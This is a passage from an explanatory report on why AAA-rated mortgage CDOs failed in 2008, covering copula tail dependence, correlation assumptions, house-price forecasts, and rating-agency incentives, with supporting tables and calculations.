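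Many of these CDOs also had the same bonds in their pools. Cordell and colleagues traced 5,496 BBB subprime bonds and found that they appeared in CDOs 36,901 times, or almost seven times each. A CDO often bought only part of a bond, so several could own pieces of the same one. A CDO could also take on a bond's risk without owning it by selling a credit default swap, a contract in which the seller covers any losses on a named bond in return for a regular premium. A CDO that sold these swaps is called synthetic. Any number of CDOs could sell swaps on the same bond, and in this way $64 billion of BBB bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets.

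If two CDOs hold the same bonds, they are likely to fail together even if the bonds are only weakly correlated. An investor who spread money across several CDOs was therefore less diversified than one would expect from the number of CDOs. The agencies rated each CDO separately, so they had little opportunity to account for the overlap.

### Why AAA mortgage bonds survived when AAA CDO tranches failed

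Ospina and Uhlig found much smaller losses on mortgage bonds. They collected the payment records of almost all the mortgage bonds issued without government agency backing. By the end of 2013, bonds issued up to 2008 with an original AAA rating had lost about 2.3% of their principal on average, and AAA subprime bonds had lost only 0.42%. The calculations exclude CDOs, so these results do not contradict the heavy losses that Cordell and colleagues found.

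The table shows their results by type of loan. The second column is calculated from their totals.

| Type of loan | Share of bonds rated below AAA | Loss on all bonds | Loss on AAA bonds | Loss on other investment-grade bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 5% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 34.0% |
| Alt-A | 9% | 10.9% | 6.5% | 57.3% |
| Subprime | 18% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 51.4% |

Subprime and Alt-A bonds lost about the same share of their value overall, but subprime deals had twice as much protection below the AAA bonds. Investment-grade bonds below AAA made up 17% of the subprime total and took 88% of the subprime losses, while the subprime AAA bonds took less than 4%.

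In the AAA stress scenario for the GSAMP deal, a loss of 17.4% left the AAA bonds intact but would have ruined a CDO that owned the BBB bonds of many such deals. A loss of 10%, the average for subprime bonds, is enough to ruin the CDO. If we ignore excess spread, that loss wipes out every tranche rated BBB+ or lower, so all the CDO's tranches fail, including those rated AAA.

Real CDOs kept some of their value because they held a mixture of assets. More than half of the $641 billion was in "high-grade" CDOs, which mainly held bonds rated A or higher, and not every BBB bond failed.

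The $420 billion in CDO write-downs is larger than the total loss on the mortgage bonds, which Ospina and Uhlig put at less than $350 billion. This is possible because synthetic CDOs could lose money on bonds they did not own. That money went to whoever had bought protection on those bonds. The hedge fund manager John Paulson made $15 billion for his fund in 2007, mainly by betting against mortgage bonds in this way. CDOs also held, or sold protection on, about $75 billion of one another's tranches, so the total counts some losses more than once. The two studies also measure losses at different dates, and part of the $420 billion is an estimate of future losses.

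These losses were concentrated in a few large firms. Citigroup wrote down $34.1 billion on mortgage CDOs, AIG $33.2 billion, Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion and UBS $21.9 billion. The major institutions in one study that MacKenzie cites wrote down about two and a half times as much on mortgage CDOs as on mortgage bonds.

Ospina and Uhlig argue that their results challenge the common view that bad ratings of mortgage bonds were a major cause of the crisis. They make a strong case that AAA mortgage bonds did far better than their reputation suggests. But their 2.3% loss is about 400 times the ten-year limit of 0.0055% for AAA securities in Moody's tables. Even the 0.42% loss on AAA subprime bonds is about 75 times that limit.

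Ospina and Uhlig's figures also apply to investors who could hold their bonds until 2013. Many banks and funds had to sell during the crisis or record losses at market prices, which fell much further than the eventual payments justified. Ospina and Uhlig cite a study of the main index of the cost of insuring AAA subprime bonds, which found that no reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults could explain the index's prices during the crisis.

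## Tail dependence and losses that arrive in the worst conditions

A senior tranche fails only in extreme conditions, so its rating depends on how a model links defaults in those conditions. The Gaussian copula has a known weakness here because its hidden variables become almost unrelated at their most extreme values, even if they usually move closely together. *On the Relative Pricing of long Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations* (Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang, 2012) cites a widely quoted February 2009 press article suggesting that Wall Street had mispriced securitized products because it used this copula despite its flaws.

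### How tail dependence differs from correlation

Suppose that two bonds have hidden variables *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that *X*₁ has come out in the lowest 1% of its distribution. The chance that *X*₂ is also in its lowest 1% shows how closely the two are linked at that level. Tail dependence is the limit of this chance at ever more extreme levels:

λ = limit, as *q* → 0, of P(*X*₂ is in its lowest *q* | *X*₁ is in its lowest *q*)

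Tail dependence is 0 for independent variables and 1 for variables that always move together. Correlation describes how two variables move together over their whole range, so two pairs of variables can have the same correlation and very different tail dependence. The table compares Gaussian variables with variables that follow a Student t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails.

| Hidden variables | Correlation | Chance at the 5% level | At the 1% level | At the 0.1% level | Limit (λ) |
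|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.3 | 14.3% | 5.6% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.3 | 23.7% | 19.1% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Gaussian | 0.8 | 49.5% | 37.7% | 26.3% | 0 |

At the 0.1% level, the t pair with a correlation of 0.3 is about 11 times as likely to be extreme together as the Gaussian pair with the same correlation. But the Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.8 is more likely to be extreme together than the t pair at every level shown, even though its tail dependence is zero. The probability falls so slowly that, at the one-in-a-million level, one variable in this Gaussian pair still has about a 10% chance of being extreme when the other is.

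The zero follows from a short calculation. When the two variables have the same distribution and play interchangeable roles, λ equals twice the chance that *X*₂ is below *x* when *X*₁ is exactly *x*, as *x* falls without limit. The factor of two appears because either variable can be the one sitting at the edge. If *X*₁ equals *x* in the Gaussian case, *X*₂ is normal with an average of ρ*x* and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), so

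P(*X*₂ < *x* | *X*₁ = *x*) = Φ( (*x* − ρ*x*) / √(1 − ρ²) ) = Φ( *x* × √((1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)) )

With ρ at 0.3, the square root is 0.73. If *X*₁ is −2, *X*₂ has to land 1.5 standard deviations below its expected value given *X*₁ to be as low, and if *X*₁ is −6, it has to land 4.4 below. For any correlation below 1, this distance grows without limit as *X*₁ falls, so the chance that *X*₂ is as low approaches zero.

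The t version of the one-factor model behaves differently from the Gaussian version because it contains a random multiplier. Frey and McNeil (2001), in *Modelling Dependent Defaults*, build it by multiplying all the Gaussian hidden variables by the same number, √(ν/*W*), where *W* is a random variable that has a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. When *W* is close to zero, the multiplier is large and pushes every borrower's variable away from the average at once. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, suggest that such a multiplier could represent a global influence, such as liquidity or the banking system's appetite for risk.

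An extremely low *X*₁ is a sign that the multiplier is large, which widens the likely range of *X*₂ as well. The range widens in proportion to the distance *X*₂ has to fall, so the chance settles at a positive value:

λ = 2 × *t*₍ν₊₁₎( −√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)) )

Here *t*₍ν₊₁₎ is the cumulative probability of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν at 4 and ρ at 0.3, the square root is √(5 × 0.7 / 1.3), or 1.64. A t variable with 5 degrees of freedom is below −1.64 about 8.1% of the time, so λ is twice that, or 0.16. With a correlation of zero, λ is still 0.08, because the two variables share the multiplier. As ν grows, the multiplier approaches 1 and the t copula approaches the Gaussian one.

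### Warnings before the crisis

Statisticians raised these problems well before 2007. *Pitfalls and alternatives*, by Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, warned risk managers in the trade magazine *Risk* that correlation is a misleadingly simple measure. In 2001, Frey and McNeil built on this work by simulating loan losses for three groups of borrowers. They chose the default probabilities and asset correlations after discussions with a Swiss bank, then kept both fixed and changed only the copula. The table shows how many of 1,000 borrowers default in a one-in-100 bad outcome.

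| Default probability | Asset correlation | Gaussian | t, ν = 50 | t, ν = 10 | t, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0.026 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| 0.5% | 0.038 | 17 | 28 | 61 | 110 |
| 7.5% | 0.092 | 222 | 241 | 306 | 396 |

In the middle group, the t copula with 4 degrees of freedom produces more than six times as many defaults as the Gaussian. The average number of defaults is the same in every column, so a copula that produces more defaults in bad outcomes must produce fewer in better ones. For example, in a one-in-20 bad outcome, the safest group has two defaults under the Gaussian copula and none under this t copula.

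Frey and McNeil advised against calibrating such a model from default probabilities and asset correlations alone. With Mark Nyfeler, they made the same point to practitioners in *Risk*, writing that models based on hidden variables can expose users to "considerable model risk" (Frey, McNeil and Nyfeler (2001), in *Copulas and credit models*).

### A correlation that rises in bad markets

By 2004, market prices also conflicted with the Gaussian model. A single correlation should have fitted the prices of all the standard corporate tranches, but dealers needed a base correlation that rose steeply from the junior tranches to the senior ones. Andersen and Sidenius (2004), in *Extensions to the Gaussian Copula*, found that these prices implied a higher probability of very large losses, and a lower probability of very small ones, than a Gaussian model with correlations estimated from data.

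Andersen and Sidenius, who worked at Bank of America, noted that a t copula or a higher correlation for every pair would make large losses more likely. Both changes also make it too likely that the pool has no losses at all. They instead let the factor loading, the weight on the shared factor *M*, depend on *M* itself:

*X* = *a*(*M*) × *M* + *v* × *Z* + *m*

The loading *a*(*M*) is α when *M* is at or below a threshold θ, and β when *M* is above it. The constants *v* and *m* give *X* a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If α is larger than β, borrowers depend more on the economy in bad times than in good ones, which agrees with evidence that share prices move together more closely in falling markets. Senior investors lose money only when *M* is low, so they face a high correlation. Junior investors can also lose money in ordinary conditions, so the correlation they face is closer to an average.

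One of their examples has a loading of 0.269 in normal conditions and 0.9 when *M* falls below −2, which happens 2.3% of the time. The overall asset correlation is only 0.17. The table compares this example with a Gaussian model that has the same overall correlation, using a large pool of loans that each have a 5% chance of default.

| | Default rate in the median state | Default rate in a one-in-100 bad state | Chance that more than 24% default |
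|---|---|---|---|
| Constant loading | 3.6% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Loading that rises in bad states | 3.2% | 67% | 2.3% |

An analyst who estimated the correlation from ordinary years would see nothing alarming in either case. Andersen and Sidenius found that May 2004 market prices for the index of North American companies fitted a low threshold and a large gap between the two loadings. Investors may therefore have believed in a rare "disaster state" in which default risk and correlation both rise.

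They also tested a rival explanation, that lenders recover less from each default when many companies default at once. After they calibrated this version to the same prices, the relative values of the tranches barely changed. But they warned that the market was very young and that temporary imbalances between buyers and sellers might be distorting its prices.

The model shows that a realistic fat tail does not require tail dependence in the strict sense. At sufficiently extreme values, only the higher loading matters, so the hidden variables in the example behave like Gaussian variables with a correlation of about 0.5. Their tail dependence is therefore zero, as in the ordinary Gaussian copula.

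### Whether zero tail dependence explains the ratings

Frey and McNeil's first simulation makes the Gaussian copula look worse than it is, because it compares copulas with the same asset correlation but different default correlations. In their middle group, the default correlation is 0.002 under the Gaussian copula and about 0.09 under the t copula with 4 degrees of freedom. A Gaussian model needs an asset correlation of about 0.5 to link pairs of borrowers that closely. It then produces about 94 defaults per 1,000 borrowers in a one-in-100 bad outcome, close to the t copula's 110. Most of the increase from 17 defaults under the original Gaussian model to 110 under the t copula therefore comes from a stronger link between pairs, which the Gaussian copula can also represent.

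The same holds for the riskier loans in this report's running example, which have a 5% chance of default. The table shows the chance of several levels of loss in a very large pool.

| Share of loans that default | Gaussian, asset correlation 0.3 | t with ν = 4, asset correlation 0.3 | Gaussian, asset correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 14.8% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| More than 24% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
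| More than 50% | 0.13% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| More than 75% | 0.003% | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| *Default correlation* | *0.10* | *0.20* | *0.20* |

Replacing the Gaussian copula with the t copula has almost the same effect as raising the Gaussian correlation from 0.3 to 0.5. The Gaussian model with the higher correlation even assigns more probability to the highest losses than the t copula does.

This is consistent with Gaussian tail dependence being zero, because that result describes the limit as each loan's default probability shrinks toward zero. Loans in a real pool have some fixed chance of default, and with any positive correlation in the model, a bad enough value of *M* makes nearly all of them default.

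Frey and McNeil ran a second simulation in which all the models had the same default probability and the same default correlation. For the riskiest group, the one-in-100 outcome was 222 defaults with the Gaussian copula, 221 with a t copula, and 216 and 231 with two other common models. The t result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Frey and McNeil had to use a t copula that was close to the Gaussian. A t copula with few degrees of freedom links borrowers too strongly to match a low default correlation, even with an asset correlation of zero, so they used 20 degrees of freedom for this group and 100 for the middle one.

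Their 2003 paper adds the Clayton copula, which has positive tail dependence for every value of its parameter. The models again differed noticeably only beyond about the 99th percentile, and the Clayton copula did not have the heaviest tail. At the middle group's default correlation, its coefficient of tail dependence is less than one in a trillion trillion, too small to make it stand out. Whether the coefficient is positive or zero does not determine whether large joint losses occur.

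AAA ratings depend on outcomes beyond the 99th percentile, since by Fitch's ten-year default rates an AAA tranche may fail only 0.19% of the time. Models with the same default correlation can give very different probabilities for such outcomes. With a default correlation of 0.10 and a 5% chance that each loan defaults, the Gaussian model gives a 0.003% chance that more than 75% of the loans default. The mixture of independence and perfect dependence described earlier, which is based on one of Li's examples, gives a 0.5% chance. Frey and McNeil derived the highest possible chance that an entire pool defaults for a given default probability and default correlation. For these figures it is also about 0.5%, so the mixture is close to the worst case.

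The choice of copula matters most for pools of very safe assets. S&P's software assumed that an A-rated bond had a 0.088% chance of default over three years, which is close to the 0.1% level in the first table. At that level, if one bond defaults, the chance that a second also defaults is 1.5% under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.3, compared with 17% under the t copula. The objection to the Gaussian copula is therefore strongest for "high-grade" mortgage CDOs, which mainly held bonds rated A or higher.

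For CDOs of BBB bonds, the correlation was at least as important. In the earlier example of bonds that have a 2% chance of default and repay 40% afterward, the senior tranche has 24% of the pool below it. These are its chances of losing money:

| Copula | Asset correlation | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.3 | 0.04% |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| t, ν = 4 | 0.3 | 0.6% |
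| Gaussian | 0.8 | 1.5% |

Only the first figure is below Fitch's 0.19%. An agency could have kept the Gaussian copula and still refused the AAA rating by using a correlation of 0.5, so zero tail dependence doesn't explain the ratings by itself. A t copula would also have required the agencies to choose the number of degrees of freedom, for which they had as little evidence as for the correlation.

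### When the losses arrive

Investors care about the state of the economy when a default happens, and even an accurate default probability leaves this out. A loss hurts more in a depression, when the investor's other assets have also fallen and cash is scarce. Economists express this with state prices. A state price is the amount investors pay today for $1 that arrives only if the economy is in a particular state.

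Suppose interest rates are zero and a claim paying $1 only in the worst 1% of economic states costs 3 cents today, three times its expected value. Two bonds each promise $1, and each has a 1% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. The first bond's default risk is unrelated to the economy, so the bond is worth $1 minus its expected loss of 1 cent, or 99 cents. The second bond defaults in exactly the worst 1% of states, so it is worth only 97 cents. Both have the same default probability and expected loss, so a rating agency would give them the same grade.

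Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) named their paper *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* after securities like the second bond. They prove that, among all securities with a given default probability, the one that fails in exactly the worst states has the lowest fair value. They call it the "cheapest to supply", because a bank that creates it gives up the least value for a given rating.

Pooling and tranching produce a security that fails almost only in the worst economic conditions. A large pool's losses depend almost entirely on the economy, so a senior tranche fails only when the economy falls below some critical level. If a bank adds more bonds to the pool and adjusts the tranche to keep the same default probability, more of the tranche's failures move into the worst conditions and its fair value falls. Investors who judge securities only by their ratings would not notice, and would pay the price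 of an ordinary company bond.

Coval and colleagues tested whether investors had done so, using the standard tranches on 125 North American companies from September 2004 to September 2007. Their test had three steps:

1. They derived state prices from five-year options on the S&P 500 stock index. An option pays out only if the index ends above or below a set level, so a range of options reveals what investors pay for $1 in each outcome.
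2. They modeled a typical company whose assets depend partly on the stock market, and adjusted it until the model matched the cost of insuring the whole index of companies for five years.
3. They calculated how much each tranche should pay and compared this with its actual yield spread, the extra interest it paid over a riskless bond.

"Economic Catastrophe Bonds" estimates that an investor in an AAA tranche could have earned four to five times the spread by taking comparable risks in the options market. Senior tranches were still much too expensive when the analysis ruled out a fall of more than 60% in the stock market over five years. They actually paid spreads close to those on individual company bonds with the same rating, which suggests that investors treated the rating as a sufficient guide.

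Collin-Dufresne and colleagues found this conclusion puzzling. The buyers and sellers in this market were mostly hedge funds and large investment banks that also traded options, so they should have noticed such a large discrepancy. The results also implied that junior tranches, which specialists usually bought, were far too cheap.

Their own model reproduces the cost of insuring the companies over every available period, not just five years. Short-term insurance cost more than gradual changes in company value can explain, because a sound company rarely drifts into default within a year. They therefore added sudden drops in the value of individual companies. These drops move some defaults to earlier years, which matters most for the bottom tranche, since a few defaults can wipe it out. The drops also make more of each company's risk specific to that company and less of it dependent on the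 economy. Losses then cluster less in the worst economic conditions, and the fair spread on a senior tranche falls.

With these changes, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues found little mispricing before the crisis. During the crisis, the annual cost of insuring the top tranche, which loses money only after losses exceed 30% of the pool, rose from 0.05% to 1%. Their model could then match senior prices only if they added the possibility of a catastrophic market crash. They could not get the price of such a crash from options, because no traded option paid out only at such extreme levels. They had to infer it from the top tranche, so only the prices of the other tranches test this version of the model.

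Their criticism of the calibration is persuasive, because the earlier model ignored market data that bear directly on how much of a company's risk is specific to that company. It weakens the claim that these particular investors overpaid. But their test compares prices in two markets, and investors in both could have underestimated the same danger. They also accept that losses on senior tranches are concentrated in the worst economic conditions. The two sides disagree about how much of the companies' risk came from the economy, and so about the strength of the shared factor.

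Both studies cover company debt, and their results on prices do not carry over to mortgage CDOs. The argument about timing applies more strongly to mortgage CDOs, because diversification within a pool of mortgage bonds has already removed most of the risk specific to each borrower. If the rating software had assumed a higher correlation, the AAA tranches would have needed more protection below them and would have been safer. But any tranche that still earned the rating would have failed mainly in a severe national housing slump, when the banks holding it were also losing money on their other mortgage assets.

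## Which assumption failed in 2008

Different analysts blame the crisis on the Gaussian copula, the correlations that the rating agencies entered into it, the belief that house prices would keep rising, or the agencies' dependence on fees from banks. One way to compare these explanations is to ask whether fixing each fault alone would have kept mortgage CDOs from getting their AAA ratings.

### Blaming the formula

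Salmon (2009) made the best-known case against the copula in *Recipe for Disaster*, a *Wired* cover story. Salmon argued that Li's formula let banks and rating agencies stop studying the loans in a pool and rely on a single correlation. That number was fixed, although real correlations change, and the managers who used it often didn't know enough mathematics to see what it left out. Banks regularly asked Darrell Duffie, who co-wrote the frailty study, to explain the copula, and each time he warned them that it was unsuitable for valuation or risk management.

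Salmon also wrote that the copula's users took their correlations from the prices of credit default swaps, which had existed for less than a decade, a period when house prices soared. This account fits corporate debt trading better than the rating of mortgage CDOs. The agencies based their mortgage correlations on company debt, judgment and past rating changes, and the main indexes of swaps on subprime bonds began only in January 2006, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. Data from a housing boom would have misled users of any other formula too.

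Kai Gilkes, one of Salmon's own sources, who had spent ten years at rating agencies, pointed to a different fault, the agencies' failure to allow for falling house prices. If they had, he said, "they would have never rated a single mortgage-backed CDO."

MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, dispute the idea that bankers trusted the copula blindly. Before the crisis, they interviewed eight modelers at banks and hedge funds, five of whom gave an opinion of the formula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth defended it as convenient but admitted that it understated extreme events. One critic called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation", because it matched market prices only if the user chose a different correlation for each tranche.

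Banks kept using it largely because of how they calculated profits and bonuses. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for $100 million, and a model values the bank's obligation at $95 million. If the bank's accountants accept the model, they can record the $5 million difference as profit on the first day, and it counts toward the trader's bonus that year. Otherwise they spread the profit over ten years, and the trader will probably leave before the end of that period.

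After Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors became stricter about such first-day profits. They wanted the model's inputs to come from observable prices and the bank to have hedged the trade, offsetting its risk with other trades. Auditors accepted correlations calculated from tranche prices with the standard copula, and the banks' risk departments judged hedges by the same model. A trader with a better model would have chosen hedges that looked wrong to the risk department. The trader could also have lost money for years while everyone else priced with the copula.

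### The correlation crisis of 2005

The copula's users had an early warning in May 2005. Banks had sold many investors securities that imitated the mezzanine tranche of a corporate CDO. In effect, the investors were insuring the banks against losses on that tranche, so the banks would lose money if the price of such insurance fell. To reduce this exposure, the banks sold similar insurance to hedge funds. The hedge funds covered the cost by selling insurance on the bottom tranche, which paid more.

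The hedge funds chose the amounts so that a general change in companies' credit quality would leave them about even, but they were still exposed to a fall in correlation. Trouble at one or two companies can damage the bottom tranche while hardly affecting the mezzanine tranche, which loses money only after several defaults.

On May 5, 2005, S&P cut its ratings of General Motors and Ford to below investment grade. One large hedge fund then seems to have closed its position by buying insurance on the bottom tranche and selling it on the mezzanine tranche. These trades raised the price of bottom-tranche insurance and lowered the price of mezzanine insurance, so other funds with the same position lost money and tried to close theirs too. On some days, no correlation in the standard model could reproduce the market's prices.

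Accounts differ on whether faith in the model caused the losses. A banker told the *Financial Times* at the time that people had thought the models "almost infallible", but a modeler told MacKenzie and Spears that nobody was stupid enough to think such a hedge covered every risk. Either way, the banks kept using the copula.

The model failed more often in 2007 and 2008, when insurance on the safest corporate tranches became very expensive. Analysts had assumed that a defaulting company always repays 40% of its debts. Under that assumption, a pool can lose at most 60% even if every company in it defaults, which limits the loss on the top tranche at any correlation. Insurance on that tranche was priced higher than this limit allowed. Analysts solved most of the problem by assuming that defaulting companies repay less in a bad economy, and they again kept the copula.

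The losses that ruined banks came from outside the departments that used the copula most intensively. One interviewee put typical losses on corporate tranches at around a billion dollars, while several firms lost more than $20 billion on mortgage CDOs. Other departments often handled the mortgage CDOs and did much less modeling. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model the firm had used, and learned that it had none of its own.

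The copula's zero tail dependence was not decisive either, since a higher correlation alone would have ruled out the AAA ratings. Salmon argues more convincingly that expressing correlation as a single number made it easy to overlook what the correlation depended on.

### Blaming the correlations

Hull and White tested how much a better model would have changed the ratings. Besides the Gaussian copula, they used a "double t" copula, in which the shared factor and each loan's own factor follow t distributions with four degrees of freedom. This makes extreme values more common. They also compared a fixed recovery of 75% on each defaulted loan with a recovery that falls toward 50% as defaults increase.

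The table shows how much protection an AAA mortgage bond needs in each version to keep its risk of loss below 0.1%, assuming 5% of the loans default on average. Real deals typically provided 15% to 25%.

| Model | Loan correlation 0.10 | Loan correlation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, fixed recovery | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Gaussian, falling recovery | 11.6% | 19.1% |
| Double t, fixed recovery | 13.6% | 21.1% |
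| Double t, falling recovery | 27.2% | 42.2% |

The AAA ratings of mortgage bonds therefore remain justified under most of these changes but not under the harshest combination. Hull notes that international bank regulators used a correlation of 0.15 for home loans, and that subprime default rates between 1999 and 2006 had been about 5% or less. The ratings were defensible given what was known then. The small losses later seen on AAA subprime bonds also suggest that the last row is too strict, although a single crisis is weak evidence about a risk of 0.1%.

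AAA tranches of CDOs made from BBB mortgage bonds lose their rating under almost any change to the model. Even the Gaussian model with fixed recovery required more than the 24% protection in the IMF's typical mortgage CDO, unless α was low. α is the share of the loans' correlation that comes from causes common to all pools. With t distributions and falling recovery, an AAA tranche needs 84.1% protection even at a loan correlation of 0.10 and an α of 0.05. At an α of 0.5 it needs 100%, so no part of the CDO qualifies for AAA. Hull concludes that less than 50% protection is hard to justify except under a Gaussian model with a low α.

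Defenders of the agencies can reply that no data on mortgage bonds supported a higher correlation between them. But several studies of companies had found that correlations rise in recessions, and Hull argues that the agencies should therefore have chosen a high α.

The agencies' main mistake may instead have been to underestimate how many loans would default. If the average default rate is 10% rather than 5%, with a loan correlation of 0.10 and an α of 0.25, the protection an AAA tranche needs in the Gaussian model rises from 16.1% to 62.3%. Much of this increase occurs because each bond in the pool now has about a 14% chance of losing money by the one-factor formula, up from 1.3%, and no longer deserves a BBB rating. An agency that is too optimistic about the loans will overrate all the bonds, so holding many of them in a CDO does not diversify away the error.

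### Blaming the forecast of house prices

*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) argues that investors understood subprime mortgages well but were far too optimistic about house prices. Its main evidence is an August 2005 Lehman Brothers report that estimated losses on a pool of new subprime loans in five scenarios.

| Yearly change in house prices | Lehman's probability | Pool loss |
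|---|---|---|
| +11% for the life of the pool | 15% | 1.4% |
| +8% for the life of the pool | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

Lehman called the last scenario "meltdown". House prices fell further than in that scenario, and a 2012 forecast put losses at about 22% for a group of deals backed largely by loans from the second half of 2005. Lehman had therefore judged the link between prices and losses about right. Analysts at other banks had too. A 2005 UBS presentation on subprime bonds had the subtitle "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices".

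Lehman's other scenarios are stronger evidence that 5% was too low than the fall in prices itself, since an event with a 5% chance does sometimes happen. Those scenarios were optimistic by historical standards. From 1890 to 2004, American house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation, yet Lehman gave a 30% chance to growth of 8% or more for years to come, even after a long boom. The optimism continued after the boom ended, and as late as September 2007 a J.P. Morgan report on house prices was titled "Near bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation).

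But Lehman's probabilities were already high enough to rule out AAA ratings for CDOs of BBB mortgage bonds. Lehman gave its "meltdown" scenario a 5% chance, about 26 times the 0.19% of AAA company bonds that default over ten years. The loss in that scenario was 17.1%, close to the 17.4% in the GSAMP stress scenario, which would leave such a CDO almost worthless. Optimism about prices can explain why people bought subprime bonds, but it doesn't fully explain the CDO ratings, because it doesn't explain why nobody applied forecasts like Lehman's to the CDOs.

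Foote and colleagues suggest that the banks, much like the rating agencies, split the work between mortgage analysts, who modeled the loans, and CDO analysts, who relied on past correlations between the bonds. While UBS was creating mortgage CDOs and investing heavily in them, its own mortgage analysts warned in published research that BBB subprime bonds would lose everything if house prices fell even slightly.

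### How a wrong forecast becomes a wrong correlation

Underestimating the chance of a national fall in house prices also makes the default correlation between mortgage bonds look too low. Suppose that prices fall sharply with probability *q*, and that each BBB mortgage bond has a 90% chance of default if they do and a 2% chance otherwise. Within each case, the bonds default independently.

A bond's overall default probability is *p* = 0.9*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*). The default correlation between two bonds is the variance of the default rate across the two cases, divided by *p*(1 − *p*):

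default correlation = *q*(1 − *q*) × (0.90 − 0.02)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

| Chance of a sharp fall in prices (*q*) | Default probability of a bond (*p*) | Default correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.04 |
| 0% | 2.0% | 0 |

If an analyst lowers *q* from 5% to 0.1%, the estimated default probability falls by a factor of three and the default correlation by a factor of 16, even though the analyst's beliefs about how the bonds respond to house prices haven't changed. If the analyst rules out a fall in house prices altogether, defaults become independent in the model.

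The correlation also depends on the gap between the two default rates, here 90% and 2%. Lehman's mortgage analysts seem to have estimated this gap well but probably set *q* too low. The CDO software had no separate inputs for the gap and *q*, so nobody had to specify whether a correlation of 0.3 meant a rare crash that destroys nearly every bond or a more common slump that destroys a few.

### Blaming incentives and lending standards

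Banks paid for ratings and could take their business elsewhere, so the agencies also had a reason to be lenient. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, looked for signs of this in 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three large agencies. On average, 63.4% of a CDO qualified for an AAA rating under the agency's own model, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%.

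The table shows the difference by type of CDO, along with the share of AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009.

| Assets in the CDO | Actual AAA share | Percentage points above the model | AAA tranches downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage bonds and other asset-backed bonds | 79.8% | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 71.5% | 14.7 | 63.0% |
| Company loans | 72.6% | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Company bonds | 72.8% | 10.4 | 24.0% |

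The agency made its largest additions to the AAA portion in CDOs where its model supported the smallest AAA share. In the lowest fifth by modeled share, it raised the AAA portion from 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the top fifth it added almost nothing. The manager's experience, insurance and other features that agencies said they considered explained very little of these additions. The agency may have been aiming for the large AAA tranche that banks wanted, though Griffin and Tang can't rule out some reason missing from their data.

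Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, more than 90% of the AAA tranches met the agency's published limit on default risk for AA but not for AAA. Nearly all CDOs issued after that month met the AAA limit. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published limits, the tranches it rated AAA would have received BBB on average. The banks could then have made the tranches smaller to regain the AAA rating.

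These departures from the model made the ratings less reliable. Among CDOs of the same type, those with larger additions were more likely to be downgraded. But the additions don't explain why mortgage CDOs did so badly, because CDOs of company loans had additions twice as large and far fewer downgrades. Without the extra 8.1 points, an average mortgage CDO would have had about 28% of its value below the AAA tranches instead of 20%, still too little to absorb average losses of about 65%. Griffin and Tang also took the agency's correlations as given, so their results don't show whether those correlations were too low.

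Benmelech and Dlugosz studied "ratings shopping", in which a bank consults several agencies and uses the most generous. They reasoned that securities with only one rating were the most likely to have resulted from shopping. After controlling for type and year of issue, they found that these securities were 6.1 percentage points more likely than others to have been downgraded by January 2008, and 13.8 points more likely among AAA securities. But only 35 of the 3,758 CDO tranches in their data had a single rating, so this kind of shopping can't explain the collapse of CDO ratings. A bank's threat to drop one agency might still have made two agencies lenient at once, which their test wouldn't detect.

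Banks did respond to lenient correlation assumptions. S&P's model for corporate CDOs had assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. When S&P revised its method in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals under review, and 14 of those deals had ratings from S&P alone. Two of MacKenzie and Spears' interviewees described using computer programs to find the highest-yielding assets that would still produce a large AAA tranche. High yields usually mean investors see high risk, so such programs tended to select assets whose risks the rating model understated most.

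Foote and colleagues doubt that bad incentives caused the crisis. They point out that the banks closest to subprime lending suffered some of the largest losses, and that Bear Stearns executives had invested their own money in its failed hedge funds. Banks paid the rating agencies to rate both mortgage bonds and CDOs, yet the AAA ratings of mortgage bonds held up far better. This is good evidence against a plan to sell investors securities that insiders knew to be worthless, but weaker evidence against bad incentives in general, because a trader who collects a bonus on first-day profits can gain from a deal that later harms the bank. Foote and colleagues themselves suggest that employees who saw the danger may have had little reason to speak up.

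Lower lending standards made borrowers more vulnerable, but Foote and colleagues argue that investors knew standards had fallen. Sellers labeled loans made without checking the borrower's income, and their data showed how common such loans had become. Rate increases at the end of teaser periods also mattered less than many accounts suggest. Only 12% of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010 had a higher payment than their original one when they first fell behind. Several kinds of risky loan began to fail in large numbers at about the same time, which fits a fall in house prices better than a flaw in any one type of loan.

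### What each explanation implies about independence

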